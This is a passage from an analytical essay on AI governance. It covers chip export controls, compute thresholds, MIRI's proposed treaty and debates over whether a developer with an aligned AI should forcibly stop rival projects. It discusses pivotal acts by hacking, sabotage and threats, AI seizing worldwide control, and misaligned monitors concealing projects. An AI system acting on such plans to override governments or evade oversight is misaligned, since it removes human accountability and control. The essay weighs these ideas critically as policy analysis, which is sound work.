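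Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. The department reversed this on 16 November 2026 with a new rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. A foreign data centre that already has such chips also needs authorisation if it later starts serving Chinese companies on that scale. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because the US government thinks buyers there are especially likely to divert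 chips. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The threshold for rented access is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could complete 10^25 operations, roughly half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, in about five months. A modest project can therefore stay below the threshold and still train a fairly large model.

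Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. *5G CATS* (2026) cites a report that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy 32,000 chips, enough to complete 10^27 operations in about a year. The real number of chips was probably smaller because smugglers charge extra. It is also unlikely that a single buyer had them all.

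In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In the cases *5G CATS* describes, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. The controls apply to sales, and the chips don't transmit their location afterward. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists two attempts to change that: in December 2025, Nvidia built technology that can verify a chip's location, and in March 2026, a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act.

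It is hard to measure how much the controls have slowed China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, but nobody knows how long the lag would have been without controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had an interest in presenting the policy as a success, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were probably "many years behind". Controls may also encourage Chinese companies to invest in domestic production, and if the companies succeed, the United States will lose much of its leverage.

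### Compute thresholds in law

Some governments also use compute to decide which AI developers have extra legal duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26. California's most demanding requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. None of these laws bans training above its threshold.

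Falling compute requirements weaken these thresholds too. If requirements fall threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 after 2.1 years. DeepSeek-V3 outscores the original GPT-4, but its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold. The European Commission can designate smaller models as risky and change the threshold, but it must first learn of a model from the developer or someone else who knows about it. A careless start-up might never exceed the threshold, and a secret project that exceeded it would not report doing so.

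### What MIRI's agreement would require

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The two countries would initially make up the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. The table lists the proposed limits on training.

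| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors consent | A week to two years |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10^23 operations | Banned | More than ten weeks |

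The ban would start at about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that. People could keep using those models but not improve them much.

Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a registered facility. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. Members would normally not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement.

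Inspectors would check what the chips at registered sites were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a declared job to see whether they got the same result. They could also require slow network cables, because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't verify a site's activities, its operator would have to switch off the chips.

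The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on distributed training methods that could evade inspection, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, could continue. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

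A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

### The authors' answer to falling costs

Scher and colleagues agree that limits on compute alone would eventually fail. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large to get the same protection. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be enough to build dangerous AI. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would also slow AI research.

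If research restrictions reduced the annual gain from 3 times to 1.2 times, the capability in the earlier example would fit under the limit after 38 years instead of 6.3. The restrictions therefore don't have to be perfect, but one large discovery could undo much of their effect. The Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another breakthrough of that size would bring the date forward by 11 years.

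Their assumption of a threefold fall is cautious, because Scher's own estimates of catch-up progress were 16-fold and higher. If the real rate is that high, the research ban has to suppress much more progress, and delaying it does more harm.

Such a ban is easier to enforce if few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Intelligence agencies could plausibly notice if many of those people disappeared into a secret programme. But tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them could try to develop a new approach with ordinary computers. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research.

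### Objections to the agreement

A country that left the agreement could move fast because it would still have its chips. In principle, a million H100s could complete 10^27 operations in 12 days, although it would probably take longer to organise a training run that large. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and to rely on verification and a firm response to any violation.

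The inspection procedure is also weak because the Executive Council must approve each special inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their intelligence agencies, but suspicion is a weaker basis than proof for a response that might be an attack on a data centre.

Another objection is that registering chips and monitoring researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit this risk but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give control of the world to perhaps one to ten people. This reply depends on somebody aligning a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely in the near future. Their stronger argument is that without the agreement there is a substantial chance of extinction.

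The agreement would also have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the current best models in about six months. If the United States and China paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most governments to join once the two leading powers agree, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure. Smaller countries might resent limits set by two rivals who control the inspections.

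They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement did not exist in 2025, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as governments become more concerned.

### Where restraint stood in late 2026

There was more talk of restraint in 2026 but few binding limits. After Amodei's September call to pace frontier AI development, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither promised to limit its compute use.

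Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The December deadline for hiring auditors may make the promise more concrete, though only for developers of the most advanced models.

Diplomacy also made some progress in September, when the White House announced that a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, and set up a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

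After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, a view that is hard to reconcile with a joint halt.

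The table assesses how far each measure reaches the projects that matter most to the proliferation argument.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Small projects | Hidden projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Binding, often revised | Mostly missed if they rent fewer than about 750 H100s or work in an unrestricted country | Found mainly by later investigation |
| EU and US state thresholds | Law | Missed below 10^25 or 10^26 operations | Missed unless somebody reports them |
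| White House accord and company pledges | Voluntary | Missed | Missed |
| US–China dialogue | Talks, no limits on training | Missed | Perhaps revealed after an incident |
| MIRI's agreement | Proposal | Covered above 16 H100s or 10^22 operations | Large ones probably found, small ones often missed |

No measure now in force restricts research into cheaper training, so the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling while governments negotiate. If they waited three years to adopt MIRI's limits and research restrictions, and efficiency kept tripling each year, the 38 years of protection in the earlier example would shrink to about 20.

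## If unsafe projects must be stopped, must an aligned AI do it?

Suppose an unsafe project gets past every existing control and will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it. The proliferation argument concludes that the first developer with an aligned AI must be the one to stop it.

It doesn't follow from the premises that an aligned AI must stop unsafe projects. If some later projects will be unsafe and one is enough to destroy the world, somebody must prevent them. According to Premise 5, an aligned AI could do it, but the premise doesn't specify who would give the AI its orders. According to Premise 4, regulation won't work, but regulators have never had an aligned AI to help them.

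AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agrees that an unsafe project will probably cause human extinction if the group with the first safe AGI allows other projects to continue. But he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows", because that group isn't the only one that can refuse to let them continue.

A proponent who concludes that the developer must act also has to assume that nobody else will act in time, that the developer can succeed despite resistance, and that the attempt removes more risk than it adds. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only a 34% chance that all three were true. The 70% is arbitrary, but each added assumption makes it less certain that the first aligned AI must stop unsafe projects than that someone must.

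### Four possible enforcers

| Enforcer | AI it would need | How it would stop unsafe projects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments without advanced AI | None | Chip registers, inspections, sanctions, force | They miss small and hidden projects |
| Governments with AI for monitoring | Reliable, but not especially powerful | The same, with AI to find the projects | A faulty monitor could overlook a project |
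| A coalition of developers and states | The leading developer's best aligned system | Shared research, defence and monitoring, with force as a last resort | Members may not agree in time |
| One developer acting alone | Powerful enough to overcome every government | Sabotage and threats | States may attack it, and nobody can hold it to account |

Governments already have courts, police and armies, and MIRI's proposed agreement relies mainly on these. As long as dangerous training requires large data centres, governments may not need advanced AI to stop it. Herd, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, expects American officials to recognise what AGI means for national security. If they recognise it soon enough, he thinks the United States might slow the spread of AGI, more plausibly by working with China than by acting alone.

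AI could help find unsafe projects once they get smaller. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites with enough chips for an unsafe project, and five of them hide one. Inspectors can't keep visiting 10,000 sites, but an AI could search power bills, shipping records and satellite images for suspicious ones. If it flags 90% of the unsafe sites and 1% of the harmless ones, inspectors get a list of about 105 sites, which they could visit within weeks.

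An AI that monitors for unsafe projects wouldn't have to overpower anyone. Yudkowsky's objection to weak AI, that the builders are about as capable as the people trying to stop them, has less force here, because a government is far stronger than most laboratories and mostly needs to know where they are. The objection still applies if the builder is another great power, or if it already has an AGI that can hide the evidence. A misaligned monitor might also conceal a project, so governments would need several monitors from different developers and could test them with decoy projects.

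In a coalition, the developer would provide its best system and the states would provide the authority to use it. This wouldn't make alignment any easier, because researchers would still have to align an AI capable enough for the task, as *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* stresses.

A developer acting alone would have to use other methods. Critch lists hacking into competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running media campaigns against them, and threatening to do any of these. Destroying the world's AI chips once would not be enough, because factories could make more. The developer would have to prevent new production for years while governments tried to stop the developer, so it would in effect govern everything concerning AI worldwide.

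One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while a ruler of the world would need no special technology. The reader thinks neither case is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some technical and some political ability.

### Would states let a developer do it?

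Several of Yudkowsky's examples involve a laboratory that gains overwhelming power and uses it for one limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. He thinks states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond.

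Even if the developer promised to restrict only computers, a government couldn't enforce that promise against somebody it can't resist. If the government learned of the plan in advance, it would have good reason to seize or attack the laboratory while it still could.

Christiano therefore expects ordinary policy to have better prospects, though he thinks success would be unusual by historical standards. Keeping everyone from building powerful AI takes international coordination of a kind that has often failed, even when the danger was clear and governments had less to gain by cheating. He still thinks success is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is by any route. He thinks only someone who knew a great deal about how governments work could justifiably be confident enough to prefer the pivotal act.

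Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of aligning a system powerful enough for a pivotal act, and then a 30% chance of carrying out the act despite resistance. Its plan has a 3% chance of success, so a policy with a 5% chance is better. But the proliferation argument concerns a developer who has already aligned such a system, and for whom the plan has a 30% chance. Christiano's comparison is therefore a good reason not to plan a pivotal act years in advance, but a weaker reason not to attempt one after aligning the system.

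Advanced AI might also make ordinary policy more likely to succeed. Critch expects companies to develop surprising capabilities before they reach AGI. They could demonstrate these to influential people outside the industry, who could then help bring in regulation.

The history of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, gives some reason to doubt this. Everyone understands why a plague is frightening, and no large industry depends on the research, yet there is no worldwide ban. AGI would be harder to ban, because fewer people understand the danger and a large industry depends on the work. However, a demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government might move officials more than a dangerous virus does, because it would threaten their own power.

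Another commenter on Critch's post thought that supporters of pivotal acts are more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments. They imagine a world in which hardly any other organisation worries about AGI, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can make the United Nations care. That was a fair description of 2022. By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were at least discussing the danger, although they hadn't agreed to limit training.

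### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch also argues that merely planning to shut down other projects by force harms the institution that plans it. Outsiders won't want to work with it, its staff will come to distrust one another, and once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors who hear of the plan, perhaps from former staff, may fear for their physical safety and take more risks to get ahead.

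*Claim*, a forum post on how credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race, turns the last of these points into a small model. Two developers can each try to build a friendly AI, and the first to succeed immediately controls all other AI development. A failed attempt causes a catastrophe. Both developers value a catastrophe at −1 and the outcome where nobody tries at 0, and each would rather succeed than see the other succeed.

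Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of success, and a developer values its own success at 1, failure by either side at −1, and no attempt at 0. If it dislikes what its rival would do with total control, it might value the rival's success at −0.5. Trying is then worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 = −0.2, and letting the rival try is worth −0.8. The developer would prefer that nobody tried, but it will try if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to. If it expected the rival to share control, it might value the rival's success at 0.8. Letting the rival try would then be worth −0.28, and the developer would try only if it thought the rival was more than 71% likely to.

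A coalition could therefore reduce the pressure to race by settling in advance how its members would share control.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware by force in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning this.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would be harder to coordinate but might not require such extreme risks. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that preventing any other AGI takes a lot of power, but unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that nobody should encourage a single actor to try. A commenter on the follow-up suggested that perhaps neither man could currently name a strategy that avoids all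 politically unacceptable steps.

### If the first attack wins, is a pivotal act easy?

Herd claims both that the first AGI owner to attack would probably win and that a pivotal act would be difficult. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* thought these claims contradicted each other, because an attacker can win for good only by stopping everyone else from building a rival AI that could displace them, and that is a pivotal act. So if the first attacker would probably win, a pivotal act can't be that difficult.

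Herd accepted that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. If AI improves slowly, a pivotal act is likely to be bloody. Decent owners may then delay it until it would be even bloodier, and the worst owner may act first.

His answer works because an attacker and a protector need different things. An attacker who doesn't care about casualties can win by starting a nuclear war, which would defeat a protector's purpose. The second half of the objection also has an exception, because an AI that kills everyone doesn't then have to stop anyone from building new AIs.

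The commenter is still right that anyone who expects attackers to win easily can't dismiss a pivotal act as impossible. But this doesn't show that the developer should be the one to act. If an AGI could stop every rival project on a developer's orders, it could also do so on a coalition's, and it might need less violence with police and armies on its side.

### Karnofsky's middle position

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a route that relies on both a developer and governments. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022), he asks what people should do if the key events happen in a world much like today's, a method he calls nearcasting. He imagines a cautious company called Magma that could, within a year, build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone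 else is likely to deploy something similar. He also imagines an international agency called IAIA that tracks such projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body founded by treaty.

Magma has to weigh the risk of deploying an AI that turns out to be misaligned against the risk that, if it holds back, a less careful company will deploy first. Karnofsky divides what follows into three phases.

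In the first phase, nobody has an AI that is both very powerful and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment, protects its model from theft and makes deals with other companies to reduce the pressure to race. The agency monitors companies and checks their security.

The second phase starts when Magma has an aligned system but others may still deploy unsafe ones. Magma works with governments and customers, using its system to strengthen defences, find cheaper alignment methods and track dangerous projects. Magma also keeps improving the system so that it stays ahead of less safe ones.

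In the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is very low worldwide, and the main danger is people who misuse AI that obeys them.

Magma and the agency share information selectively throughout. A warning about how misalignment arises could make even a careless company safer, but a copy of Magma's model could let that company cause a disaster. Much information is harder to classify because it helps people make AI both safer and more powerful. Karnofsky would sometimes share such information with cautious developers without publishing it, but he leaves open how to decide which developers are cautious.

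If all this isn't enough, the agency can recommend that governments suppress dangerous projects through sabotage or the threat of military force. Aligned AI might help them detect violations or supply the technology to enforce a ban. As a last resort, Karnofsky can imagine Magma and the agency supporting the use of an AI that might be misaligned, if waiting seemed even more dangerous. He sets a high bar for this because people tend to think the world is better off if they act first.

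Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency are well-intentioned and trust each other, which he acknowledges is rosy. Time may be a bigger problem. If Magma needs eight months to verify its system, as in the earlier example, a two-year lead leaves 16 months for the second phase and a six-month lead leaves none. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, but it wasn't established until 1957. An AI agency would therefore have to exist before anyone knew how long the leader's head start would be.

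### When is intervention worth the risk?

Whoever the enforcer is, it should intervene only if the risk it adds is smaller than the risk it removes:

m + w + a < p × s

Here p is the chance that an unsafe project causes a catastrophe if the enforcer does nothing, given everything other people are doing, and s is the share of that risk that intervention would remove. The risks of intervening are m, the chance that the enforcer's own AI is misaligned and causes a catastrophe; w, the chance that the attempt starts a catastrophic war; and a, the chance that somebody permanently abuses the power the attempt creates. The formula treats all these outcomes as equally bad and ignores the small chance that more than one occurs.

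The table applies it to one developer who considers the same act in two different worlds.

| | Governments do nothing | Governments already inspect most projects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without intervention (p) | 60% | 15% |
| Share removed (s) | 70% | 70% |
| Risk removed (p × s) | 42 points | 10.5 points |
| Misaligned AI (m) | 8 points | 8 points |
| War (w) | 10 points | 10 points |
| Abuse of power (a) | 7 points | 7 points |
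| Risk added | 25 points | 25 points |
| Intervene? | Yes | No |

The developer's AI is equally good in both worlds, and the answer changes only because governments act differently. A developer with an aligned AI therefore can't tell whether it should act without also knowing what governments are doing.

The first column also depends heavily on m, which the developer is poorly placed to judge. If m were actually 30% instead of 8%, the act would add 47 points of risk and remove only 42. When several developers each make this estimate, the one that most underestimates its own risk is likely to act first, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

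Passing the test isn't enough if another enforcer would do better. Suppose governments have so far done nothing, and a coalition would remove 60% of the risk, or 36 points, while adding only 6. It would reduce the total risk by 30 points, compared with 17 for the developer acting alone. If the developer could try only one option, it should try to form a coalition if the chance of success was above 57%. If it could still act alone after being turned down, it should ask first even when the chance was low. At a 40% chance, asking first would reduce the risk by about 22 points on average. But asking reveals the plan and takes time, which a developer whose nearest rival is a month away may not have. Either the disclosure or the delay could make it impossible to act alone later.

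### How long must prevention last?

Stopping today's unsafe projects gains little if people can start new ones next year. At the rate of decline assumed earlier, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $600 in ten years unless enforcers also slowed research on chips and algorithms.

Even good enforcement becomes unreliable over a long period. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once is about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty. Keeping the fifty-year chance to 10% would require an annual chance of about 0.2%. The chance that somebody abuses the enforcer's power also grows the longer the enforcer has it, so the term *a* in the inequality depends on how long prevention lasts.

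If the danger is misalignment, prevention could end once an alignment method was cheap and reliable enough that even careless builders would use it. Karnofsky doubts that alignment will be solved at a single moment. He expects a series of alignment problems for systems of different capabilities. Enforcers could therefore relax the rules gradually, allowing a more capable kind of system once independent teams had tried and failed to break its alignment method.

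No alignment method would end the danger of misuse. The moratorium Herd hopes for would end when its enforcers handed control to an AI with good values of its own. A commenter on his post objected that nobody could undo this if the values were wrong, and that even a well-meaning AI would have effects nobody could foresee, as the industrial revolution did when it changed the climate. The commenter preferred an AI that follows instructions, perhaps from a United Nations commission. That would keep the decision reversible, but somebody would have to police misuse indefinitely. Governments are better suited to this permanent task than a company, because voters can replace some governments.

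Somebody also has to decide when the danger is over. A developer that had stopped everyone else on its own would make that decision itself, and would lose its monopoly if it decided the danger had passed. A coalition could agree in advance that its powers expire every five years unless most members vote to renew them. But if members let the powers expire too early, every halted project could restart at once, using chips that had improved for five more years.
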